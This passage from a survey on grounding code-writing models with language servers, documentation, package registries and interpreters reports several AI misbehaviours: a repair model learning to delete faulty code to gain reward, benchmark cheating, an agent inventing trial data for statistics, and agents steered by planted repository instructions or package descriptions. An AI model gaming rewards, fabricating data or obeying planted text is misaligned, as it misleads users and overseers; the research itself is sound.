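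The scoring of the rename task favored text search, because part of the check was a text search for the old name. If the old name remained in a comment, that counted as a failure even though the program would still run. The paper's abstract gives the basic language server a failure rate of three-quarters on this task, but the results show one-third. The limitations section lists edits and TypeScript as untested, although the results cover both. Parts of the text probably describe an earlier stage of the work.

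The pattern still makes sense, because each tool did badly where you would expect from how it works. An agent can start with a text search, which uses few resources, and turn to the language server if the results include many unrelated matches. To rename a function, it needs the server to distinguish functions that share a name, and text search to find mentions of the name in comments and strings.

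### Do lookups reduce invented names?

Xu counted false call sites and tokens, and Song and colleagues counted solved problems, but neither study counted fabricated names in new code. The closest evidence comes from Lean, where proofs cite earlier results by name from a library called Mathlib. *VERITAS* (2026) indexes 176,873 theorems and lemmas (supporting results) from Mathlib, so a model has many names it could get wrong.

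In an example from *Construction-Verification* (2026), a model had to show that the convex hull of a set is the intersection of all convex sets containing it. The model cited `convexHull_eq_sInter`, which does not exist. In Mathlib, the theorem is called `convexHull_eq_iInter`.

Such errors are common when models work without tools. In *MA-ProofBench*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write whole proofs in mathematical analysis, and found that the two main causes of failure were hallucinations about Mathlib and incomplete proofs. The best model, GPT-5.5, proved 16% of the undergraduate problems in eight attempts. *FATE* (2025) also counts it as a hallucination when a theorem exists but its conclusion has a different form from what the model expected. Checking that the theorem exists would miss this kind of error, but requesting its type could reveal it.

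Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, measured the effect of lookups. GPT-5.2 translated 400 theorems from English into Lean, without proving them. The researchers switched three aids on and off in every combination: compiler feedback, a search tool for checking whether a name exists and what its type is, and drafts from a specialized translation model. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and another model judged that it meant the same as the original.

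The search tool raised the share of faithful translations by an average of 12.4 percentage points without compiler feedback, but by only 1.2 points with it. The smaller gain is to be expected because both aids draw on the same installed copy of Mathlib. If the model uses a name that does not exist, the compiler will report it anyway, a little later.

The search tool changed how the agent worked. In one recorded run, the agent looked up `Polynomial.IsConstant`, `Polynomial.eval`, `Polynomial.isConstant` and `Polynomial.natDegree`, then expressed "not constant" by requiring that `natDegree` is not zero. Across the runs that didn't use the translation model, the agent called the compiler 1,050 times with the search tool and 1,496 times without it, but the 1,726 searches it made brought its total tool calls higher. The study did not count invented names, and the search tool included web search,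 so even the 12.4 points are only indirect evidence that lookups reduce fabrication.

Newer models show the same pattern on much harder work. In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) had agents prove advanced theorems that required new definitions and lemmas. The agents could search Mathlib with Loogle and check code with Lean by running snippets or building the whole project. Arnal's team took tools away on a set of 72 problems.

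| Tools available | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All (three runs) | 36–38 solved | 43–44 solved |
| All except Loogle | 35 | 44 |
| All except the two ways to check code | 1 | 4 |
| Only file tools | 1 | 1 |

The agents did about as well without Loogle, though they could still search Mathlib's files by text. They failed almost completely when they had no way to check code. *WybeCoder* (2026), which covers proofs that programs are correct, also found that library search tools added cost without raising the success rate.

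Lookups may be most useful right after an error. When Lean reports an unknown name, the software in *VERITAS* splits that name into words, searches Mathlib for them and shows the model the three closest matches. This applies De-Hallucinator's idea, using the invented name as the query. In a trial on ten theorems, the model used one of the suggestions in 23 of 32 cases. The paper does not report how many of those repairs worked.

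Researchers still expect agents with search tools to make up names. The instructions for the agent in *AIProver* (2026), from October, list invented lemma names as a mistake to avoid and tell the agent to search whenever it is unsure.

### Turning diagnostics into a training reward

A language server's answers could also help train a model. In reinforcement learning, a coding agent often gets its reward only at the end, when the tests pass or fail, so it is hard to tell which of its many steps helped. Yifan Zhang proposes adding a reward after each step, based on what the language server reports.

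The first part is a score for the current state of the project:

Φ = −w_D × D + w_S × S + w_A × A

D is the number of diagnostics. S, between 0 and 1, measures how safe it is to apply the planned edit. A, also between 0 and 1, is the tool's confidence that it has found the code the agent meant. The weights w set how much each part counts. The reward for step t is the change in this score, minus a penalty for tool errors:

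r_t = γ × Φ_t − Φ_(t−1) − w_E × E_t

E_t is 1 if the tool reported an error, such as an edit that could not be applied, and 0 otherwise. The discount γ controls how much later results count and is 1 in the simplest case.

In one of Yifan Zhang's examples, an agent previews renaming `load_data` to `read_data`. The diagnostics fall from 5 to 2, safety rises from 0 to 1, and confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.94. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the reward is

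0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 1.924

If nothing improves and the edit causes a conflict, the reward is −0.5, from the penalty alone.

The paper proves two properties, neither of which shows that a higher reward means better code. First, the recorded reply is identical each time if the project, the tools and the request stay the same and the server behaves consistently, so anyone can recompute the reward later. Second, with γ = 1, the reward is never negative when no part of the score gets worse and no tool error occurs. This follows directly from the formula, because every term is then zero or more.

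With γ = 1, each step's starting score cancels the previous step's final score, so the total over a task is the final score minus the initial score and any penalties. An agent therefore gains nothing by creating errors and then fixing them. But deleting a function that contains six errors would earn it 0.5 × 6 = 3 points, if nothing else changed. When Sun and colleagues rewarded a C++ repair model for producing code that compiled, it learned to do this. Replacing a fabricated name with a real but wrong one would also earn points.

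Zhang intends the reward to be added to one for completing the task, which should make deletion less attractive. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding rewards based only on changes in a score like Φ does not alter which behavior is best overall, which supports this design. Zhang points out that this guarantee no longer holds once the penalty for tool errors is included. Zhang does not train a model with the reward or test it with an agent, so its effect on fabricated names is unknown.

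## Looking names up in documentation and package registries

A language server is most useful for a project's own code. For a function in an outside library, a model can look up the name and arguments in the library's documentation. Before installing a library, it can look up the package name in a registry such as PyPI or npm.

### From a guess to a documentation entry

Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, tested lookups on programs that use Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. In one task, a program has connected to Microsoft's file storage, where a stored file is a "blob". The model has to complete the second of these lines:

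```python
# Mark blobs or snapshots for deletion
response = client.
```

1. The model guesses without help. Suppose it writes `client.remove_blobs(old_files)`, which does not exist.
2. The software turns the guess into a search query and looks for entries with matching words in an index of the two companies' interfaces. As in De-Hallucinator, a wrong guess can be a good query.
3. It adds the best match to the top of the prompt. The entry gives the real name, `delete_blobs`, the one required argument, `blobs`, and the optional ones, such as `delete_snapshots`.
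4. The model writes the call again.
5. To check the result, the software creates an empty function with the documented parameters and passes it the model's arguments. Python raises an error if a required argument is missing or if an argument's name is made up.

Jain and colleagues used the last step only for scoring, but a working system could use the same check. The check can't detect an argument with the right name but a bad value.

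An index like this has to be built and kept up to date. The web search in Majdoub and colleagues' system avoids this, but it needs a second filter to remove examples that are outdated or don't suit the task.

### Names alone are not enough

The benchmark, CloudAPIBench, has 622 short Python tasks. Jain and colleagues counted how often each call appears in The Stack v2, a large public code dataset for training models. They classed a call as rare if it appeared at most 10 times and as common if it appeared more than 100 times. GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, wrote valid code for 93.66% of the common calls but only 38.58% of the rare ones.

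They then varied how much documentation the model received. The table shows the results for StarCoder2 3B when the search always found the right entry.

| Added to the prompt | Valid calls | Average tokens added |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.8% | 0 |
| Name | 52.7% | 36 |
| Description | 53.2% | 79 |
| Name and list of arguments | 86.8% | 53 |
| Description and list of arguments | 87.1% | 95 |
| Full documentation | 88.8% | 685 |

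With only the name, almost half of the calls were still invalid, so the arguments must have caused many of the errors. Adding the list of arguments fixed most of these errors and took up little space. The rest of the documentation helped very little.

### When documentation makes the answer worse

A real search sometimes finds the wrong entry. To measure the effect, Jain and colleagues set their search to include the right entry only half of the time. The table shows the share of calls that were valid without documentation and with one retrieved entry.

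| Model | Common calls, without | Common calls, with | Rare calls, without | Rare calls, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | 84.4% | 67.3% | 11.6% | 46.1% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 88.8% | 69.8% | 24.7% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 90.2% | 69.3% | 34.8% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 54.6% | 38.6% | 47.9% |

Documentation helped every model with rare calls but hurt every model on common ones. GPT-4o's score on common calls fell the most, by 39 percentage points. Its scores with documentation were all close to 50%, the share of documentation entries that were correct. It seems to have used whichever entry it received, even for calls it could get right without one. The prompt included an instruction to use the entry as a reference.

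Documentation made StarCoder2 3B worse at common calls unless the search was right more than 80% of the time. These models are all old, and a current one might be better at ignoring irrelevant entries.

### Two triggers for a lookup

One remedy is to add documentation only when the model seems to need it. Jain and colleagues tested two ways of deciding.

An index check looks up documentation only if the name in the model's first guess does not exist. With this rule, StarCoder2 3B wrote 85.4% of common calls correctly, slightly more than without documentation. But its score on rare calls fell from 46.1% to 36.0%, because the check skipped the lookup whenever the name existed, even if it was the wrong name or had the wrong arguments. On average, the index check scored 55.0%, barely better than the 54.5% from always adding documentation.

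The other trigger uses the model's confidence, which Jain and colleagues define as the probability of the least likely token in the name. If a model gives `delete` a probability of 0.95 and `_objects` a probability of 0.40, its confidence is 0.40. They left out the call's arguments because a low probability there may only mean that several values would work. For StarCoder2 3B, the best results came from looking up any call with a confidence below about 0.7 to 0.8. With a higher threshold, unnecessary lookups began to hurt performance on common calls.

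They then combined the two, so that the software looked up a call if its name did not exist or the model's confidence in it was below 0.8. The software retrieved documentation for 3.4% of common calls and 50.6% of rare ones. With the same unreliable search, GPT-4o's score on rare calls rose to 55.4%, and its score on common calls was 94.2%. Its average over all tasks was 74.6%, compared with 66.4% without documentation and 51.5% with documentation every time.

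The combination still misses confident mistakes. Without documentation, GPT-4o got 61.4% of the rare calls wrong, but only 50.6% of all rare calls triggered a lookup. So in at least 11% of the rare tasks, it made an invalid call with a real name and high confidence, without triggering a lookup.

Finding the right documentation is also easier in CloudAPIBench than in most real work, because each comment describes a single call. *DeepGroundRepair* (2026), which generates deep-learning programs, points out that earlier work on documentation does not address the gap between a general request and the many specific functions it requires.

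In more recent work, Ashik and colleagues found that structured documentation improved results on changed libraries more than a larger model or a prompt that encouraged reasoning did, although models could still write code for the old interface. Some of the errors would be hard to check for. One model calling `cubature`, a function in the scientific library SciPy, gave the rule's name as `genz-malek` instead of `genz-malik`. An empty-function check would accept this mistake because the parameter exists and its value is ordinary text.

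### How often models invent package names

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Aleksandr Churilov repeated an experiment that Spracklen and colleagues presented at USENIX Security 2025. In the original experiment, 16 models wrote 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

Churilov gave the same prompts, about 40,000 questions on Python and JavaScript, to five newer models in April 2026. The models had no tools.

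| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest rate per answer partly because it declined to answer, or returned no usable code, for 31.5% of the prompts.

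The best model in the original study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, so the best commercial models had not clearly improved in two years. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test, did about as well as the others. The newer models' true rates may be somewhat higher, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and may have been in their training data.

All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker who registers one of them could reach users of several companies' models at once. More than half of these names are one character away from the name of a real package.

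### Import names and package names

The first version of Churilov's paper, from May 2026, reported higher rates (4.62% to 6.10%) and 127 shared names. A November revision replaced an old package list with checks of the live registries and lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

The largest correction concerned import names, which the first version had treated as package names, so it counted some correct code as wrong. A Python package can have one name for installing and another for importing. For example, a program that contains `import yaml` needs the package PyYAML. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this error accounted for 189 of 1,394 supposed inventions. Another 51 were packages that already existed but were missing from the old list.

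The comparison with 2024 is rough because Spracklen's figures did not go through the same correction. Without the correction, the newer models would look slightly worse than the older commercial ones.

The same mismatch can make an existence check accept the wrong package. To read tables from PDF files, a Python programmer can install `tabula-py` and then write `import tabula`. A model that has seen the import line many times may suggest `pip install tabula`. PyPI has a different package with that name, so the check passes.

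Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found `tabula` and similar names in code written by two small Llama models. Their tool first checks whether a name exists on PyPI, then judges existing packages by details such as whether they link to a GitHub page. It flagged 179 names, counting repeats, and about half of them were on PyPI. They conclude that half of the models' hallucinations are already there as low-quality lookalikes.

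That estimate is probably too high. The tool collects names from import lines as well as install commands, and many of the names it flagged are correct in an import line. `from PIL import Image` is the normal way to import the package Pillow, and `pil` accounts for 36 of the 90 flagged names that exist. Another 18 flags are for `tabula`, `faiss`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, which are also correct import names. Raj and Sahu did not inspect each flagged package, and they wrote about a third of their prompts to provoke mistakes.

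The tool usually failed to correct the bad names it detected. When it flagged an answer, it queried the model again at a higher temperature, which fixed only 28 of 114 failures. A larger Llama model then fixed only 14 of the 85 it received, often failing because it invented the same names as the smaller one. Raj and Sahu suggest using a model from another developer as the backup, but did not test this.

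### Names that someone registers later

A package that does not exist today may exist next month. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) within about six months. One of the new packages contained malware, two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. People also register such names to keep attackers from using them, so a registration does not show bad intent.

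The list of names that all five models invented had been public by accident for those six months. Only one name on it was registered, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. But the comparison was too small to detect anything except a large effect, such as an increase from 1% to about 10%.

The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had previously hosted malware. For 13 of them, npm had replaced the malware with a harmless placeholder. A simple existence check would therefore accept these names, although the packages the user wants aren't there.

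### The same models with and without web search

Coding agents can look up a package before recommending it. According to the security company TrendAI, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can do this with web searches and documentation lookups. But the most detailed comparison of models with and without such tools covers projects on the code-sharing site GitHub rather than packages.

When a user asks an agent to download a GitHub project by name, the agent also needs the name of the account that owns it, such as `kavishdevar` for `librepods`. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested models on ten popular projects from 2025, first without tools and then in Cursor CLI, a coding agent that can search the web. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong address.

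| Model | Wrong without tools | Wrong in Cursor CLI | Runs in which it searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.3% | 0% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5% | 71.5% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | 99.9% and 85.7% | 1.5–8% | 59–99% |

The two conditions also used different prompts, so search may not explain the whole difference. Without tools, the models were wrong only 0.9% of the time about five famous projects from before 2019. This fits the earlier finding that lookups matter most for what is rare or new in the training data.

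In another experiment with three models in Cursor CLI, 93.4% of the addresses were correct when the agent had searched and 0.9% when it had not. The agents chose when to search, so this was not a randomized comparison. But the models could rarely give the correct addresses without tools, so searching probably accounts for most of the gap.

The agents skipped the search in 32% of these runs, and the wording of the request strongly affected whether they searched. When asked to "clone" `librepods` (GitHub's term for downloading a project), Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched and was always wrong. When asked to print the command for cloning it, the model searched 80% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash searched 95% of the time for the first request and 10% for the second. Both requests depend on the same missing fact, so these agents were not reliably searching when they needed to. An index check like the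 one Jain and colleagues tested does not depend on the wording.

Searching didn't always help, either. When asked to clone a project called `antigravity-manager`, Gemini 3 Flash searched every time and still gave the wrong address in 55% of runs, because another project fit the name about as well. Spira and colleagues also showed that anyone could register some of the invented addresses, and that agents that downloaded a project from such an address sometimes followed harmful instructions in it.

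### When the documentation is wrong

Official documentation can also name a package that does not exist. Some websites publish an `llms.txt` file, which Common Crawl describes as a short guide for language models to the site's most important pages. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that researchers had examined these files on the websites of large companies and defense contractors. Of 6,214 sites, 120 had a file that pointed to a package or web domain nobody had registered. Possible causes include renamed packages, copying errors and text that a language model had made up.

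The researchers registered some of the names with packages that sent them a report when installed. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The agents that installed the packages included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

Before the researchers registered these names, checking the registry would have exposed the error. Afterwards, the names appeared in both the registry and the official documentation, so an agent that consulted both would have found no reason to doubt them.

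The marketing-data company Ahrefs analyzed traffic to 137,000 sites and found that 97% of the `llms.txt` files had no visits in May 2026 (*We Analyzed 137K Sites*). But coding agents do read some of them, and Claude Code was the second most frequent visitor among the AI tools that Ahrefs could identify.

An invented name can also spread from one document to others. A researcher at the security company Aikido found more than 200 GitHub projects with commands to run `react-codeshift`, an npm package that did not exist. By the time the researcher registered the name to keep attackers from using it, the number of projects had grown to 237. These copies make a false name look well established to an agent that searches for it, and they could end up in the training data of later models.

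### Stronger checks on a package

Software can check more about a package than whether it exists, but each of these checks has gaps.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Age | A name that someone registered last week | An old package that is not the intended one |
| Publisher | A package with no known maintainer or public source code | A publisher with a convincing profile |
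| Downloads | An obscure lookalike | A lookalike that many people install by mistake |
| Match with the described purpose | A real package for a different task | A misleading description |
| List of approved packages | Anything that nobody has reviewed | The wrong choice from the list |

The older package can be the wrong one. The current package for Haystack, a framework for building applications on language models, is `haystack-ai`, while `haystack` is a different PyPI entry that a model may have learned from older text. An age limit also rejects good new packages. A 30-day limit protects against a newly registered malicious package only if someone discovers the malware within that time.

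Raj and Sahu found that a simple rule for checking a package's publisher worked as well as their trained classifier. The rule accepts any package that has a listed maintainer or a link to GitHub. But their test sets had only 2 to 12 bad names for each model. They also note that PyPI normally does not disclose maintainers to outside software, so the rule usually depends entirely on the link. An attacker can easily add a link, and Raj and Sahu did not test the rule against packages designed to pass it.

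Download counts include packages installed by mistake. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* describes a malicious npm package called `unused-imports`, whose name resembles that of the real `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. It still had 233 downloads a week in February 2026, although npm had already blocked it. Requiring a high minimum number of downloads would exclude this package, but also many legitimate ones with few users.

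Comparing a package's description with the task should catch an honest mix-up such as `tabula`, but it is much weaker against deception because the publisher writes the description. DZone also reports on a campaign in which attackers wrote package descriptions to make coding agents recommend the packages. The security company ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to a North Korean group.

An approved list does not rely on information from the publisher, but someone has to review each package and keep the list current. Software can apply the list after the model has finished writing or while it is still writing. *PackMonitor* (2026) does the latter, and aims to eliminate invented package names by monitoring names during decoding. As with method names, the model can still pick the wrong valid option, such as `tabula` instead of `tabula-py` when both are on the list.

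## Computing values with an interpreter

An interpreter can compute a number, so the model no longer has to predict its digits. Documentation and package registries can show that a name exists but not that a number is right.

### One call, step by step

Suppose a user asks for 47,389 × 6,214.

1. The model writes a tool call that contains a short program, `print(47389 * 6214)`.
2. The surrounding software pauses the model and passes the program to a Python interpreter. This usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little damage.
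3. The interpreter runs the program, which prints `294475246`.
4. The software adds this output to the text, after the model's code.
5. The model resumes writing. It now predicts each token from the question, the code and the output together, and answers 294,475,246.

The model still writes the answer one token at a time, but copying nine digits from a few lines above is much easier than multiplying. If the program fails or gives only part of the answer, the model can write another, and the steps repeat. (A model can also claim to have run code that it never ran.)

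### The first program-aided models

Two groups proposed this division of labor in November 2022. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) prompted Codex, then OpenAI's code model, with a few solved problems whose steps were lines of Python. They compared this with chain of thought, where the model reasons in words and does the arithmetic itself.

Half of the numbers in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, are whole numbers from 0 to 8. The researchers therefore made a harder version by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. Codex solved 23.1% of these questions with chain of thought and 61.2% with code. In 16 of 25 questions compared across both versions, the worded reasoning was nearly the same for small and large numbers, so the errors came mostly from doing the calculations rather than choosing them.

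Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) made the other proposal in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. On FinQA, a set of questions about companies' financial reports, writing programs raised Codex's score from 40.4% to 64.5%. Code is especially useful for repeated steps. A model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting 50 in a row right, but a program can do all 50 in a short loop.

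### Scores with and without tools in 2026

Newer models also score higher with tools, though published comparisons rarely isolate the interpreter's effect. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions in many subjects, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. GPT-5.4 went from 39.8% to 52.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 44.4% to 51.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 40.0% to 53.0%, which Anthropic (2026) corrected from 53.1% after improved checks found three more cases of cheating. The tools in the Mythos test included web search as well as code execution, so some of the gain probably came from looking up facts.

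Other tests report a single score per model. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) tests models on the taxes and benefits of 100 US households, and in September GPT-6 Sol gave the exact amount 95.0% of the time. Plotly's *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a 43-item exam on which no model earned an A until July 2026. By November, four models had passed every item. Plotly, which sells data-analysis software, designed the exam. Both results show that current models are good at this kind of work, but they don't show how much of that is due to running code.

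### What the interpreter guarantees

An interpreter guarantees only that the value is what this program returns. Suppose a user asks how much 1,000 will be worth after ten years at 5% compound interest, and the model writes:

```python
principal = 1000
rate = 0.05
years = 10
print(f"{principal * (1 + rate * years):.2f}")
```

The program prints `1500.00`, which is correct for simple interest, where only the original 1,000 earns interest. With compound interest, each year's interest earns interest too, so the formula should be `principal * (1 + rate) ** years`, which gives 1,628.89.

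Every name in the faulty program exists, every type fits and the arithmetic is exact, so none of the tools described so far would report an error. A second calculation, such as one that prints the balance for each year, could expose the mistake. With compound interest, the balance after two years should be 1,102.50, but simple interest gives 1,100.00. However, if the model has misread the question, it may repeat the mistake in the check.

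Rounding can also change the answer. If the program rounds the growth factor from 1.6289 to 1.63 before multiplying, the result is 1,630.00. If it rounds the balance to the nearest cent every year, with half cents going up, the result is 1,628.91. That would be correct for a bank that rounds this way, so the question has to include the rounding rule. Python's ordinary decimal numbers are also approximations, which is why `0.1 + 0.2` gives `0.30000000000000004`.

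### Wrong numbers going in

A correct formula gives a wrong value if the model enters the wrong data. Chen, Ma and colleagues reviewed 198 answers, all marked wrong, that Codex's programs had given to questions about financial tables and text. In 47%, only the input values were wrong. In another 33%, only the logic was wrong, and in 15% both were. The remaining 5% turned out to be correct. So 62% involved a wrong input, which the interpreter could not detect.

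Codex is out of date, but a model can still copy the wrong number into its code. A program that reads the table from a file avoids copying errors, though it can still read the wrong column.

In a worse case, the model invents some of the data. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent using the model MiniMax-M3 that had to combine the results of several published trials. For one source, its web tool returned a message that the figures were in tables stored as images, which the tool could not read. The agent then estimated average weight gains in its code from fragments of text and an assumed baseline of about 2,800 grams. The program computed effect sizes, confidence intervals and a p-value of 0.047 from this mixture of real and invented data.

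The statistics did come from running the code, but they looked far more precise than the data allowed. The paper calls this kind of failure rare. It also notes that the agent used some real values and labeled the step a "reconstruction", so this was not a clear-cut fabrication.

### Numbers that go wrong after the run

The model can also make a mistake when turning the program's output into an answer. In an example from Chen, Ma and colleagues, a program calculates that two trains will meet 2.05 hours after 11 a.m. That is 1:03 p.m., since 0.05 hours is 3 minutes, but a model converting the time without code could easily write 1:05. It is safer to have the program print the answer in its final form.

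Longer reports contain many numbers that the model could confuse. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines papers written by AI research agents. In a hand-labeled sample, about four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's own files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

This is much like using an identifier that exists but is the wrong one. Software that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the logs would accept most of these errors. Catching them would require linking each number in the paper to the run that produced it.

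Agents can also add explanations that the data do not support. In *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), researchers sampled 1,850 findings that agents reported after exploring databases, and counted those that were true but could not be derived from the data, such as a change in a company's finances that the agent attributed to an acquisition the data did not mention. Most models produced no such findings in the sample, and for the others they made up less than 5%. Because the count covers only true statements, it leaves out miscopied numbers and false explanations.

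### Better answers, weaker reasoning

Some tasks have a numerical answer but mostly require reasoning. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested how an interpreter affects models on competition mathematics. They built a benchmark, PyMath, from 1,679 problems for which GPT-5 judged Python helpful but not sufficient. Two of the researchers checked 40 problems by hand, and both agreed with about three-quarters of GPT-5's selections.

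Seven models attempted 1,000 of the problems with and without an interpreter. The study measured the share of correct final answers and applied three measures of reasoning only to solutions with a correct answer.

The miss rate is the fraction of steps in a reference solution that are missing from the model's solution. For the win rate, GPT-5 compared a model's two solutions to the same problem, shown in random order. It scored each from 0 to 5 for errors of logic, assumption, strategy and arithmetic, and the solution with the lower average score won. The step score comes from a smaller model trained to judge whether each step of a mathematical solution is correct.

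In each cell of the table, the first figure is without the interpreter and the second is with it.

| Model | Correct answers | Miss rate | Win rate | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 / 28.7% | 45.7 / 49.9% | 58.6 / 41.4% | 93.0 / 88.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 / 27.0% | 48.1 / 49.9% | 54.4 / 45.6% | 88.6 / 85.9% |
| o4-mini | 45.1 / 64.4% | 45.5 / 47.6% | 49.0 / 50.9% | 73.6 / 67.9% |
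| GPT-5 | 67.5 / 71.9% | 38.8 / 43.8% | 56.0 / 44.0% | 57.5 / 50.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 / 25.1% | 54.2 / 56.6% | 52.7 / 47.3% | 65.0 / 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 / 45.7% | 40.2 / 40.9% | 54.6 / 45.4% | 81.5 / 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 / 40.5% | 50.9 / 52.8% | 41.3 / 58.6% | 77.9 / 57.8% |
| Average | 37.8 / 43.3% | 46.2 / 48.8% | 52.4 / 47.6% | 76.7 / 71.1% |

The interpreter raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on average, but most of this came from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. The other five models gained only 1.3 points on average, and GPT-4.1-mini solved 13 fewer problems, which may be due to chance.

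GPT-5 also labeled the errors in each solution. With the interpreter, arithmetic errors became rarer, but logical errors, unsupported assumptions and unsuitable strategies became more common in nearly all the models, and fewer solutions were free of errors.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use the term tool-induced myopia for when a model with an interpreter narrows its reasoning to what the interpreter can compute. In most models, the gap in reasoning grew with the number of interpreter calls. That doesn't prove the calls caused it, because harder problems probably lead to both more calls and weaker solutions. The researchers did rule out code length and complexity as an explanation, since neither went with a significantly higher miss rate.

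### Searching instead of proving

One of the problems asks for all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a script that tried all 15 ways of pairing the numbers, for each starting number up to some limit. It found three sets, which start at 1, 2 and 6. For example, 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. The model concluded that the search "strongly suggests" there are no others.

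The answer is right, but the search alone does not rule out a fourth set beyond the limit. A little algebra does. If the set starts at n, the sum of two products is at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), which uses the four smallest numbers. The third product is at most (n + 4)(n + 5). The two sides can be equal only if

2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20

which simplifies to (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0, so n cannot be more than 6. After that, a script that checks n from 1 to 6 completes the proof. The search was a reasonable thing to run, but the solution lacked the reason why it could stop.

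That reason matters when a pattern fails beyond the values tested. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39. A script that checked only those values would find no exception, but at n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

### How far the PyMath results go

In this study, GPT-5 selected the problems, compared the solutions, counted the missing steps and labeled the errors, and was also one of the seven models tested. Any bias toward its own work should have little effect on the comparisons, because both solutions always came from the same model. A more serious risk is that GPT-5 prefers solutions that look like textbook proofs. The study reports no check of GPT-5's comparisons against human graders.

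The measures also give conflicting results. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems, more than any other model, yet GPT-5 judged its solutions better with the interpreter 58.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4's step score, however, fell by 20 points. The step scores are hard to trust because they rank GPT-5, the most accurate model, last. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that the models that produce such scores do poorly on long solutions.

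Even without an interpreter, the average miss rate is high: correct solutions lacked 46.2% of the reference steps, probably in large part because a problem can have several valid solutions. The rise of 2.6 points is small by comparison, though it appeared in all seven models.

The researchers also checked ten solutions per model by hand, choosing ones that had a correct answer but did badly on all three other measures. They found tool-induced myopia in 38 of the 70 (54.3%). These were the most suspicious cases, so the share among all solutions could be much lower.

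It is also debatable whether a correct answer with a thin justification is a hallucination. The study counts it as one, but under the definition used here it isn't, because nothing in the answer conflicts with the facts. Gemini's phrase "strongly suggests" fairly described its evidence. If the model had written that the search *proved* there were no other sets, it would have made a false statement about its own work. The distinction may not matter to a user who needs only the number, and the solution is incomplete either way for a user who needs a proof.

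### Training a model to use code as support

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. In the simpler one, they added a sentence to the prompt to instruct the model to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically.

The other was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to write the preferred one. The preferred solutions came from GPT-4.1 with the extra sentence in its prompt. To make the rejected ones, the same model rewrote part of each solution to rely on the code's output and skip steps. Both versions kept the same intermediate and final results, so the training could not simply reward correct answers.

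| GPT-4.1 | Correct answers | Miss rate | Preferred to the ordinary version with an interpreter | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an interpreter | 24.6% | 48.1% | 54.4% | 88.6% |
| With an interpreter | 27.0% | 49.9% | – | 85.9% |
| With an interpreter and the extra sentence | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
| With an interpreter, after training | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3% |

The extra sentence eliminated most of the gain in accuracy. Training preserved the gain, and GPT-5 preferred the resulting solutions, but the 0.6-point improvement in accuracy amounts to only six problems out of 1,000. The step score fell with both remedies. Training may have mainly taught the model to write out its derivations more fully, which would make the judge prefer its solutions and lower the miss rate without making the reasoning sounder.

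### When the code keeps failing

An error message shows that something is wrong with a program, but repeated failures seem to make the model's later work worse. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PRUNETIR*, counted failed tool calls when Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Runs that ended in a correct answer averaged 2.0 failed calls, compared with 14.6 for runs that ended in a wrong one. In at least half of the wrong runs that used the tool, every call failed.

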